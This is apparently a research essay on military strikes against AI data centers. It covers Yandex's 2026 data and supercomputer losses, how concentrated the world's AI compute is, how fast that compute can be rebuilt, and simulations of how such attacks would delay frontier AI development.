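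Yandex Disk, which stores people's personal files, has the clearest record of recovery. Yandex had restored access to 96 percent of the service's data by late October (Агентство городских новостей «Москва», *Восстановлен доступ к 96% хранящихся на «Яндекс Диске» данных*), 99.55 percent by November 19 (Коммерсантъ, *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры*, 2026) and 99.99 percent by December 2, eight weeks after the first strike (Ведомости, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы*, 2026).

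Most of the files that people could not open in October still existed. Yandex told users that a file they could not open was not necessarily lost, and that it was spreading the load over independent outside sites and returning files gradually to keep the service stable. The shortage of working machines slowed the return of surviving data. An AI developer could face the same delay in recovering its model weights if the drives were intact but in a building without power, and other services were already waiting for every replacement machine.

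### The 2.84 percent that Yandex lost

On November 10 Yandex announced that it had restored 97.16 percent of customer data in Yandex Cloud, its business service, and that the other 2.84 percent could not be recovered. It said this data was lost because the equipment was critically damaged and the platform held no backup. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, even though the attacks had reached half of the company's data centers.

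Meduza estimates the possible loss at about 100,000 terabytes in tens of millions of files, based on Yandex's 2025 results. That is the size of 50,000 finished models with a trillion parameters each. The estimate treats the 2.84 percent as a share of everything stored in Yandex Cloud. The Moscow Times describes it as a share of the data that the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller. Customers may also still have some of the data on their own equipment, since Yandex mentioned only backups on its platform.

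The percentage of bytes lost is a poor measure of the harm. Some of the lost files were probably unwanted old logs, while others may have been a small firm's only accounts. A research group that rented a few accelerators might keep its training checkpoints on the same rented disks, and losing them would set the group back by weeks but barely change Yandex's total.

Before the attacks, customers had to switch on backups themselves. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex now switches them on for every new virtual machine unless the customer declines. Many of the customers who lost data had probably never deliberately chosen to go without a backup. A developer could make the same change for its own researchers, so that each new training project sends checkpoints to another city from the start.

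Yandex also waived its cloud fees until the end of October and is spreading its cloud computing over a growing number of independent sites in Russia. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* had earlier announced a different approach, a new availability zone for 2026 close to the company's existing data center in the Vladimir region, with a delay of less than a millisecond between the two. The short delay suits banks, but the proximity puts both zones within reach of the same raid, and Vladimir was one of the places Ukraine attacked.

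### Whether the supercomputers survived

Yandex's three AI supercomputers were in two of the buildings. Chervonenkis, the most powerful of Russia's publicly disclosed supercomputers, and Lyapunov, which ranks third, were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. Yandex trained its language models, including YandexGPT, on them, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026).

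A week after the first strike, four computing specialists argued that the machines had probably suffered serious damage, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which first ran on the site T-invariant. By their account, a fire could ruin a supercomputer without reaching its racks, because Yandex cools its data centers with outside air, which fans pull through filters and push past the servers. During a fire, that air carries soot. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, so particles can bridge the closely spaced conducting lines on a server's circuit boards and cause short circuits. Combustion products can also corrode the connections.

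The specialists expected cleaning to take months and replacing the damaged Nvidia chips to take years. They also thought liquid-cooled equipment would have fared better. Yandex had begun installing such equipment in the summer of 2026, but the specialists doubted that the company had finished.

On October 26, in its first comment on its three supercomputers since the attacks, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and in more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). It said they would go back to supporting its services and training its language models "once brought back online". Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) adds that Yandex was still setting them up at new computing sites. Yandex told the state newspaper Российская газета that the three are independent clusters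 and that it would put each in a different place (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026).

Neither account is easy to confirm. The specialists knew how the cooling worked but had to infer what the smoke had done, and their argument depends on where the fires burned, whether the fans kept running and how dirty the filters were. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it had strong reasons to reassure investors and customers, and three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Both could be partly right, because a server that passes a test in October may fail from corrosion in January.

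The best evidence that the machines survived would be their return to useful work. As of early December, there was no public report that they had restarted or that Yandex had resumed training on them. Moving a supercomputer and reconnecting its power, cooling and network can easily take several weeks, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that they are damaged. But they add nothing to national capacity until they restart, whether or not they are damaged.

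### Why Russia cannot simply buy more

Yandex's three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. When Yandex announced the machines in 2021, it listed about 3,800 of these chips in total. Their raw speed matches that of roughly 1,200 of Nvidia's later H100s, which would fit in about 150 servers. Any large cloud company could spare that many. The 13 American data centers that Epoch AI counted average the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s each, so Yandex's three machines together have less than 1 percent of the computing power of an average site.

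Russia has difficulty getting permission to buy AI chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States has since required a license to export chips such as the A100 there. Russian buyers can still go through intermediaries in other countries, but they pay more, cannot rely on the manufacturer for repairs, and risk losing a shipment if authorities enforce the export rules. Buying a few chips this way is much easier than buying hundreds of matching servers and the network equipment to join them into one cluster.

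This explains why the two repair estimates are so far apart. Kommersant's experts estimated six months for the damaged equipment in general, much of which is ordinary servers and power gear. The specialists in Meduza's article estimated years for Nvidia chips. A country under sanctions can restore its email long before it can replace a training cluster, and it loses more with each destroyed accelerator than a country that can order new ones.

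Martin expects the strikes to set Russia's AI efforts back further but to have little influence on the global race, because Russia already trails the United States and China, by as much as three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university. Meduza warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November, but that forecast depends on the damage being serious. If Yandex is right about the machines, Russia has lost the use of them only for some weeks or months.

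### What the attacks did to models

No developer has publicly reported losing a frontier model's weights or a frontier training run in either attack. Amazon's notices concern general cloud services. Some customers may have stored models there, but nobody has named one. Yandex has not reported losing any weights. It had released the weights of a smaller model, YandexGPT 5 Lite, for public download in 2025, so a strike on Russia could not have destroyed every copy.

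What happened to customer data is the closest evidence here of how model weights would fare, because both are stored as files. At both companies, customers with a usable copy outside the damaged equipment kept their data, while the rest depended on what the company could salvage. This is consistent with the expectation that keeping more copies in separate places makes total loss less likely. It is little evidence about the harder problem of protecting weights from theft at the same time, since a bank that restores its records in Frankfurt doesn't have to keep them from the most capable spies.

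Yandex has not disclosed whether a training run was under way on October 7. If one was, it stopped for at least 18 days, because the supercomputers were still offline when the company described them on October 26. Redoing any work not saved off site would add to the delay, unless Yandex could recover a checkpoint from storage in the damaged buildings.

Almost all the figures come from the two companies. A cloud company gains nothing by announcing that it has permanently lost customers' data, so the losses in Amazon's September notice and Yandex's 2.84 percent figure are probably not exaggerated, although Yandex could have chosen a way of counting that made the loss look smaller. Yandex's claim that the supercomputers are unharmed deserves less trust, because the company would want to say so whether or not it was true.

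The rescue of those machines would also be hard to repeat with a much larger cluster. At eight accelerators per server, 3,800 A100s fill about 470 servers, which a company can load onto trucks and install in any buildings with enough power. A developer with 190,000 H100s would have to move nearly 24,000 servers and find a site with hundreds of megawatts of spare power.

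## How concentrated compute is and how fast it can be replaced

A developer that loses its main site has to rely on accelerators that are already running elsewhere or still on order. The larger the site's share of the country's compute, the fewer accelerators remain. The slowest step in building and equipping a data center determines how soon more arrive.

### Counting the accelerators

Most public estimates of AI compute come from Epoch AI, which uses several methods. Its *Data centers* estimates compute site by site and covers 99 AI sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers find sites through news, permits, company statements and satellite images. They estimate each site's power from its cooling equipment, then infer the number of chips from the power and from what the owner has been buying. They expect a power estimate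 to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

On December 3, 2026, the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list held an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The list can miss sites below 100 megawatts, leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and is less complete outside the United States. In March, the listed sites' share was 26 percent, when *Largest AI Data Center* put them at 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Some of the increase comes from Epoch AI adding sites to its list, so it does not show that compute has become more concentrated.

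Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead uses chip designers' revenue and disclosures, along with analysts' estimates. The top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. It counts chips on delivery, when some have no data center to go into yet, and does not subtract retired chips, so it somewhat overstates the capacity a country can use.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent. Other estimates for China are higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China had 15 percent of the computing power in a dataset of large clusters, and the United States 75 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth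 of the world total.

ChinaTalk's figure includes computing that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, some of it in other countries. The chips abroad would survive an attack on China, but the host government could cut off access to them, so they are a poor substitute for domestic chips if the host is also an enemy. Smuggling makes China's total more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data they use as a lower bound.

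Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, built a model of national AI power on an earlier version of Epoch AI's site data. They kept the 11 of 19 projects that had complete figures, 10 in the United States and 1 in China. Together these held about 3 million H100-equivalents. Project Rainier, the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 472,000 of them and drew 751 megawatts. Epoch AI now estimates that the campus has 818,000 H100-equivalents and draws 1,037 megawatts, so the paper's figures would badly understate how much computing capacity would be lost if it were destroyed today.

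The paper's conversion to raw speed also needs correcting. Clancy and Naugle assume each H100-equivalent performs 4 quadrillion operations a second, which is about what Nvidia lists for calculations that can skip zeros. Epoch AI uses half that figure because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs do not skip them. The error doubles the estimated speed of every site, so their relative sizes stay the same.

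Clancy and Naugle, the Federal Reserve and ChinaTalk are not fully independent sources, because all three take at least some of their figures from Epoch AI. A mistake in Epoch AI's estimates would carry over to theirs.

### The share held by the largest sites

The largest site has 1,246 megawatts for computing hardware, or 8 percent of the capacity of all 99. If every site gets the same amount of computing from a megawatt, these are the shares:

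| | Of the 99 sites | Of the world | Of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Five largest sites | 28% | 13% | 18% |

The imagined developer's data center, with 5 percent of its country's chips, is therefore about as important to its country as the largest American site is to the United States. Because Epoch AI's coverage is uncertain, the five largest sites could hold from 8 to 22 percent of the world total. Counting chips instead of megawatts gives a similar share. The five have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of the world's stock if that stock has grown 2.5-fold a year since March.

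The largest site's share of the world's AI compute has probably changed little over time. The single-site record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and the world's total has grown at about the same pace since 2022.

A site is also usually too large for a single strike to destroy. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same owner or operator. At one of the largest campuses, Epoch AI estimates 147 megawatts of total power per building, so destroying one building would remove only a fraction of the site's capacity.

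A smaller site can matter as much in a country with less compute. A Huawei data center in northern China has 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one, but China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. The Huawei site therefore makes up about half as large a share of its country's compute as the largest American site does.

Compute is far more concentrated by owner than by site. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An attacker could reach all of a company's sites through a flaw in the software that runs them, whereas a drone can reach only one at a time. Concentrated ownership would also help after an attack, because a handful of companies could redirect most of the surviving chips without negotiating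 with anyone.

### Which surviving chips could take over

Training and inference mostly use the same accelerators, but totals in H100-equivalents don't measure the fast network that training also needs. Ten thousand chips spread across fifty small sites count the same as ten thousand in one hall, although an ordinary training run could move only to the hall.

Buildings are less interchangeable than chips. Clancy and Naugle cite power densities of 100 kilowatts or more per rack for training centers and 15 to 30 kilowatts for inference centers. Above about 100 kilowatts, a rack needs liquid cooling, which is hard to add to a building designed without it. A developer that salvaged servers from a damaged training center could not simply move them into an inference center with empty floor space. Using a training center for inference is easy, because its servers can answer queries without being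 moved.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how the world's compute divides between training and inference. Clancy and Naugle use a consultancy's estimate that training recently took nearly 70 percent of AI data center capacity. Brookings cites both the International Energy Agency, which sees a decisive shift to inference, and a report in which Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute call the trend unclear. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

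In 2024 most of the research half went to experiments rather than the big training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. So a company that loses its main training cluster could first pause its experiments and give those chips to the interrupted run, and take chips from customers only if that was not enough.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to work outside the leading developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available for anyone to rent. That figure excludes chips set aside for American frontier labs, chips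 sold to China and chips whose owners do not offer cloud services.

Other customers already use most of the chips available to rent. Estimates of spare capacity differ. Clancy and Naugle assume that inference servers run at 40 percent of capacity on average and training servers at 80 percent. On that assumption, a country that lost half its inference chips could answer the same queries by running the other half at 80 percent, but only if people spread their queries over the day. Epoch AI puts average power use at large AI data centers at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which leaves much less to spare.

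Some accelerators are also too specialized to reassign freely. Half of the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 are of one type, designed for reading the prompt, the first stage of answering a query. Their slower memory makes them less useful for work that moves more data.

### Rebuilding one site

Epoch AI puts the cost of a large AI data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. If an attack destroys the servers and networks but leaves the building and power supply intact, the developer still has to replace about two-thirds of the investment.

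Many of the steps can run in parallel. A developer can order transformers and chips the day crews start clearing the ground, so the total wait is the time the slowest item takes, plus the time to install and test everything. If the building takes 15 months, the transformers 30 and the chips 9, paying extra to get the chips in six months would not shorten the wait.

The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the sites Epoch AI follows, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. These are peacetime figures for new sites. A developer rebuilding on its own land already has the site and perhaps the permits, but must clear the wreckage and may have to wait until crews can work safely.

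Brookings notes that connecting a new site to the grid can take years in parts of the United States, even though the country supplies power to new sites faster than most. Some developers avoid the wait by building a power plant next to the data center, but gas turbines are in short supply. If a damaged site still has its grid connection, rebuilding there could be much faster than starting elsewhere.

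That connection is useless without transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, which draws on reports from 2023 and 2024, gives delivery times of more than two years in one passage and more than four in another, up from less than one year. According to the paper, only two American factories can make the large units needed for the data centers most important to defense.

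Companies can open a whole site in under two years, even though the transformers alone take longer to get, probably because they order equipment long before construction starts or run on their own power at first. After an attack, the developer would not have that head start unless it or the government had spare transformers in storage. The institute recommends a national reserve of key grid components. Backup generators would also need replacing, though many of the largest sites now have far less backup power than their peak demand.

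Cooling is hard to separate from the building. The newest racks need pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that most older data centers lack, so a developer looking for temporary space can't use just any building with enough power. The network also needs fiber-optic equipment to carry data between racks. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, China dominates production of a key component of that equipment, which lets Beijing delay an American cluster even after its chips have arrived.

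Rebuilding a destroyed site requires electricians, pipefitters and engineers, and Brookings lists skilled construction labor among existing shortages. A single site could draw crews from projects across the country. If ten were destroyed at once, their owners would compete for the same workers, and the average rebuild would take longer than peacetime records suggest.

### The slowest link, with and without chips

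For a country that can buy chips freely, the slowest part to replace is usually the power supply, meaning the grid connection and its equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the major chip designers together had sold by the end of 2025. At that rate, Nvidia would make enough chips for the world's largest site in a little over three weeks. Other customers have already ordered those chips, so someone would have to wait longer, but a government could arrange that much faster than it could get a large transformer built.

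Newer chips also ease the power shortage. Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. If so, a developer that lost a site full of Blackwells could regain the same computing power with less than a fifth of the electricity, perhaps at a part of the campus that still had power.

Under export controls, chips are the slowest part to replace. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent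 of Nvidia's through 2028.

China is better placed for the rest of the supply chain. It makes more than 70 percent of the world's transformer steel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, so it could probably restore a site's power sooner than an American company could. It would then have trouble getting enough chips to fill the site. Russia's chip problem seems more severe, since the specialists estimated that replacing Yandex's Nvidia chips would take years.

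Export controls can change quickly, however. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Washington can withdraw export licenses in a crisis, which is when China would most need replacements. The United States is also vulnerable, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A war that stopped those shipments would make chips the slowest part to replace for nearly everyone.

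### How long a country needs to recover

A country can regain its old capacity much sooner than it can rebuild any particular site, because sites that were already under construction keep opening. The speed depends on how fast it was growing. Set capacity before the attack at 1, and suppose that planned additions would multiply it by *g* each year. After *t* years, the plan would have added *gᵗ* − 1. If an attack destroys a share *L* of capacity and a fraction *k* of the planned additions still arrives, the country is back at its old level when *k*(*gᵗ* − 1) = *L*, or

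*t* = ln(1 + *L*/*k*) / ln(*g*)

Suppose a country's plans would double its capacity in a year. If it loses half its capacity and its additions continue as planned, it needs about 7 months to recover. If it loses 90 percent, it needs about 11 months, only four months more. But if the additions also fall by 90 percent, recovery takes about 3.3 years.

The real industry has been growing faster than that. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes an early surge.

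| Attack | Capacity doubles yearly | Grows 2.5-fold | Grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half lost, additions as planned | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 90% lost, additions as planned | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 90% lost, additions cut by 90% | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

The 2.5-fold column is the better guide because it is based on more recent sales and gives the more cautious answer. Both rates are global. They should be roughly right for the United States, which receives most of the chips, but a country with two or three sites may add nothing for a year and then double its capacity in a month.

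The short recovery times assume that the attacker leaves the construction sites and the supply chain alone, and that work continues without a break. If all construction stopped for three months and then resumed where it had left off, every figure in the table would rise by three months.

Growth in chip additions affects recovery time even more than the size of the cut. In the bottom row, the country receives only a tenth of its planned additions, but that tenth still grows 2.5-fold every year. If additions instead stayed at a tenth of their rate on the day of the attack, the country would need nearly ten years to regain its old level of compute. A cut in chip supply that also prevented factories from expanding would therefore do far more lasting harm than one that only reduced shipments.

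China falls between these cases. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it lost 90 percent of them and could replace them only with Huawei chips made at the 2026 rate, recovery would take about two years. Other Chinese chipmakers and growing memory production would shorten that, while running out of foreign memory would lengthen it. The United States would recover from an equally severe loss in about eight months if the 2.5-fold trend held.

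A country that has regained its old level of computing power is still behind its own plans. On the same trend, a country that lost half its capacity would have 80 percent of what it had planned after one year and 92 percent after two. After a 90 percent loss, the figures are 64 and 86 percent. An unattacked rival growing at the same pace would keep a lead equal to this shortfall, even after the attacked country had replaced everything it lost.

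## Simulated strikes on national compute

After an attack, a country that keeps adding chips can regain its old computing capacity within months, but how much later its best developer would finish a more powerful model is a separate question. A 2026 simulation estimates this delay for the United States and China, assuming the attacked country keeps racing toward superintelligence. Its author concluded that even very large attacks on compute would delay superintelligence by a few years but not prevent it. Delaney mentored the author, and Abecassis and Khoja, who disagree about MAIM, both commented on the work.

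### Measuring progress in effective compute

The simulation tracks effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer with 10 times as many chips as before, and algorithms 20 times as efficient, has 200 times the effective compute. If an attack then destroys nine-tenths of the chips, the developer still has 20 times the effective compute it started with, because the algorithms survive.

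The simulation's author expects most future growth in effective compute to come from software. Hardware could supply roughly a thousandfold increase by 2030. A model with ten billion times the effective compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would therefore need a further ten-millionfold increase from better algorithms.

The calculation has four steps:

1. The author sets a target, the effective compute needed to train an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, or one that is superintelligent. The forecasting group AI Futures Project supplies both benchmarks.
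2. A forecast of the world's compute, divided with Epoch AI's data, gives each country's capacity month by month. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, as the United States restricts imports, smuggling and cloud rentals.
3. AI Futures Project's model of software progress turns the compute available for research into better algorithms.
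4. The author removes the compute that an attack would destroy, runs the forecast again and compares the two dates on which the country reaches the target.

The third step matters because an attack leaves the developer with fewer chips both for training the next model and for the experiments that improve its methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasts that split AI research into many tasks, estimated how many of them AI could do, and combined that labor with experiment compute to predict gains in software efficiency. In these models, research becomes harder as the easy improvements run out, but AI researchers can compensate by adding more and better labor.

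### Four kinds of attack

The author tried attacks on installed compute, on the factories that make and package advanced chips, on both together, and on new data centers as they opened. A simple estimate helps to explain the results. Let a country's capacity be 1 on the day of the attack, and suppose that it planned to multiply this by *g* each year. A project with a constant share of that capacity expects to finish a model in *T* years. If the attack destroys a share *L* of installed compute and construction continues as planned, the project finishes after *t* years, where

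(*gᵗ* − 1) / ln(*g*) − *L* × *t* = (*gᵀ* − 1) / ln(*g*)

The right side is the computing the project had planned, and *L* × *t* is what it loses with the destroyed chips. With 2.5-fold yearly growth, a 90 percent loss and a model due in one year, *t* is 1.42 years, so the model is five months late. The last two columns of the table use the same method for each kind of attack, leaving out software progress and treating any cut in chip supply as permanent.

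| What the attack destroys | Result in the simulation | Simple estimate, model due in 1 year | Simple estimate, model due in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute | Very little effect | 5 months | 2 months |
| 90% of new chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in development | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| Both | Slightly longer peak delay, and still effective late in development | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
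| Both, and 90% of the new capacity that still opens | Much the longest delay | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |

Losing installed chips matters little in the simulation because the country was about to add many more. Planned capacity after three years was almost 16 times the original, so losing 90 percent of the original capacity would leave the country only about 6 percent below its plan. The result was similar for every loss between 50 and 90 percent, provided that the country kept building.

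Attacks on the chip supply, by contrast, are weakest when the model is only months away, because most of the chips it needs are already running. They do more damage to a model that is years away, since they remove most of what the country would have installed later. Combining the two kinds of attack makes supply attacks effective even against a model that was nearly finished, because a country that has lost its installed chips needs new ones to complete it.

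Continued destruction is far more damaging because compute has diminishing returns. Each chip lost reduces research more than the one before. In the harshest scenario, damaged factories make few chips and the attacker destroys most of those once they are in data centers. A defender that can keep even a small stream of new chips out of the attacker's reach therefore benefits disproportionately from them.

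All of these are large military campaigns. The author expects an attacker to have to hit several dozen targets, many with more than one building, in the territory of a nuclear power. The simulation does not estimate how many of the attacks would succeed. Its charts plot delay against the share of compute destroyed, so a mistake about how concentrated compute is would change the number of targets but not the delay from losing a given share.

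### Three years, or one to five

The author estimates that attacks on compute would cause a delay of roughly 1 to 5 years, with a maximum of three years for attacks in the last year before superintelligence. An earlier attack can cause a longer delay because more of the compute the country needs is still unbuilt, and because its researchers have not yet found the algorithms that would make up for the missing chips.

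An attack on installed compute alone would probably cause a delay of less than a year, which is below the one-to-five-year range. If cutting the chip supply causes a delay of at most about five years, and that is nearly ten times the longest delay from destroying installed chips, then destroying installed chips causes a delay of at most a little over six months. The one-to-five-year range describes a campaign that also reaches the factories or keeps hitting new sites.

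The simple estimate for continued destruction in the last year is more than four years, compared with the simulation's limit of three. Software progress probably explains most of the difference. While the project waits for hardware, its researchers keep improving their methods on the remaining chips, and each improvement reduces the hardware needed.

An attacker would also face a timing problem, because governments would have the clearest evidence of a dangerous project in its last year, when an attack achieves least. China depends on Nvidia chips, so attacking America's supply would damage its own. The author considers a preemptive Chinese strike almost infeasible for these reasons, and because of the number of targets and the likelihood of retaliation.

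### Giving one project most of the surviving chips

The defender's strongest response in the simulation is to pool its compute. The government takes 90 percent of both surviving and new chips and gives them to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research and training. In the scenario that combines attacks on data centers and factories, pooling nearly cancels the delay.

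Handing most of the surviving chips to one project has such a large effect because even the leading developer starts with a small share of national compute for research. Suppose it uses 15 percent of the country's accelerators. In the simulation, customers' queries initially take 37 percent of that compute, which leaves about 9.5 percent of national capacity for research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's chips and the government gives the developer's project nine-tenths of the rest, the project has 9 percent of the original capacity, almost as much as its researchers had before.

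If the attack destroyed only half the country's chips, the project would end up with 45 percent of the original capacity, nearly five times its old research budget. The author found that attacks on the chip supply alone could also let the leading project finish sooner than if nobody had attacked. An attacker could therefore speed up the work it wanted to stop if it frightened the government into pooling.

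Pooling will probably help less than this, for two reasons. First, seized chips are spread over many owners and buildings, so they would suit experiments and running AI systems that do research better than one large training run. Moving people, software and data onto them would take weeks or months, and the delay would continue in the meantime.

The other reason is that the simulation compares a country that pools its compute after an attack with one that would never have pooled without it. But a government that believed superintelligence was a year away might pool anyway, and the author thinks the same fears that lead to strikes would encourage nationalization. If the government had already given the project 90 percent of national capacity, the attack would cut that to 9 percent and there would be nothing left to pool. A state that plans to seize compute before a crisis therefore should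 not count on pooling to recover from an attack.

### Whether construction would continue

In the simulation, the attacked country keeps to its construction plans. The author accepts that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for data centers that an enemy is bombing, but assumes that the government would spend whatever was needed.

Funding for AI data centers had become less certain even without attacks. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes a stock market crash in November 2026 that erased about $3 trillion in value, and attributes it to doubts about AI revenue. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors pull back, a government that took over the building program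 would be paying for a program that was already losing money before any attack.

Slower construction after a strike makes the delay much longer. Suppose a country loses 90 percent of its compute and then builds on a path of 1.5-fold yearly growth instead of the planned 2.5-fold. A model due in one year would be about 15 months late instead of five.

An enemy could also slow construction without weapons. Clancy and Naugle warn of information campaigns that amplify local anger at data centers and at the power and water projects that supply them. In the United States, such a campaign would build on an existing backlash against data centers, which MacCarthy and Klaus call a crucial element in the Democrats' victories in the 2026 midterm elections. The claim that a 90 percent loss has little lasting effect therefore depends on voters, lenders and construction crews continuing to cooperate after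 the attack.

### Whether software would keep improving

The author's confidence that an attacked country would eventually succeed depends on an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives this a probability of about 60 percent. It estimates that automating AI research will make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Progress then accelerates if *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, is above 1, and slows if it is below 1. Forethought's median for *r* is 1.2, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could easily slow down.

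Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a higher guess, that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates research at a company that goes as fast as it can. Losing nine-tenths of the hardware would be small by comparison, but the company would need hardware to produce the gain, and estimates of how much differ widely.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives one way to calculate how much a loss of compute would slow AI research. In its economic model of the period between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. A 90 percent cut in compute leaves research at 32 percent of its old speed, and a 99 percent cut leaves it at 10 percent.

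The equations Gan used can also estimate the delay from an attack, though Gan did not study attacks. In the baseline, compute doubles every six months and the period lasts 18 months. If an attack one year before the end destroyed 90 percent of compute, and the attacker kept destroying 90 percent of new capacity, the end would come about 13 months late. If the attack came three months before the end, the delay would be about five months. If the attacker hit only installed compute a year before the end, and building continued, the delay would be two to three months.

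Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* has a comparable rule of thumb: a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years. These figures fit the strike simulation well but don't fully confirm it, because Gan took the 18-month baseline from AI Futures Project, whose work also underlies the simulation. The square-root rule is also an assumption, and nobody has tested it on a leading developer that lost 90 percent of its chips. A reviewer of AI Futures Project's model listed several uncertain inputs that could each stretch the step from automated coding to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. One is how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow progress, and the strike simulation depends most on this input because a 90 percent loss is a tenfold cut.

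Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, rule out a software explosion altogether. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, that experiments need compute, and that extra researchers, human or AI, cannot substitute for it. With *A* for the efficiency of algorithms and *E* for experiment compute, they write

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*¹⁻ᵝ × *E*ᵏ

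where *β* and *k* are positive constants. Over time the growth rate of *A* settles at *k*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Progress then becomes proportional to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the rate of progress.

They measure progress by *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI agent succeeds at 50% of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the logarithm of time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as their theory predicts. The trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and they describe the evidence as limited.

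Whitfill and colleagues then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer than any in the strike author's range, even though no chips are destroyed, because the effect of slower growth increases each year. Under this theory, a country could lose 90 percent of its compute and still recover if it returned to its planned growth, but one whose construction industry never regained its old pace would fall further behind each year.

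### Staff, data and weights

The simulation removes only compute. The developer keeps its researchers, code, training data, checkpoints and finished models, and can use them as soon as it has chips. This assumption is plausible for files, which are easy to copy, but less certain for researchers if a large strike hits the cities where they live.

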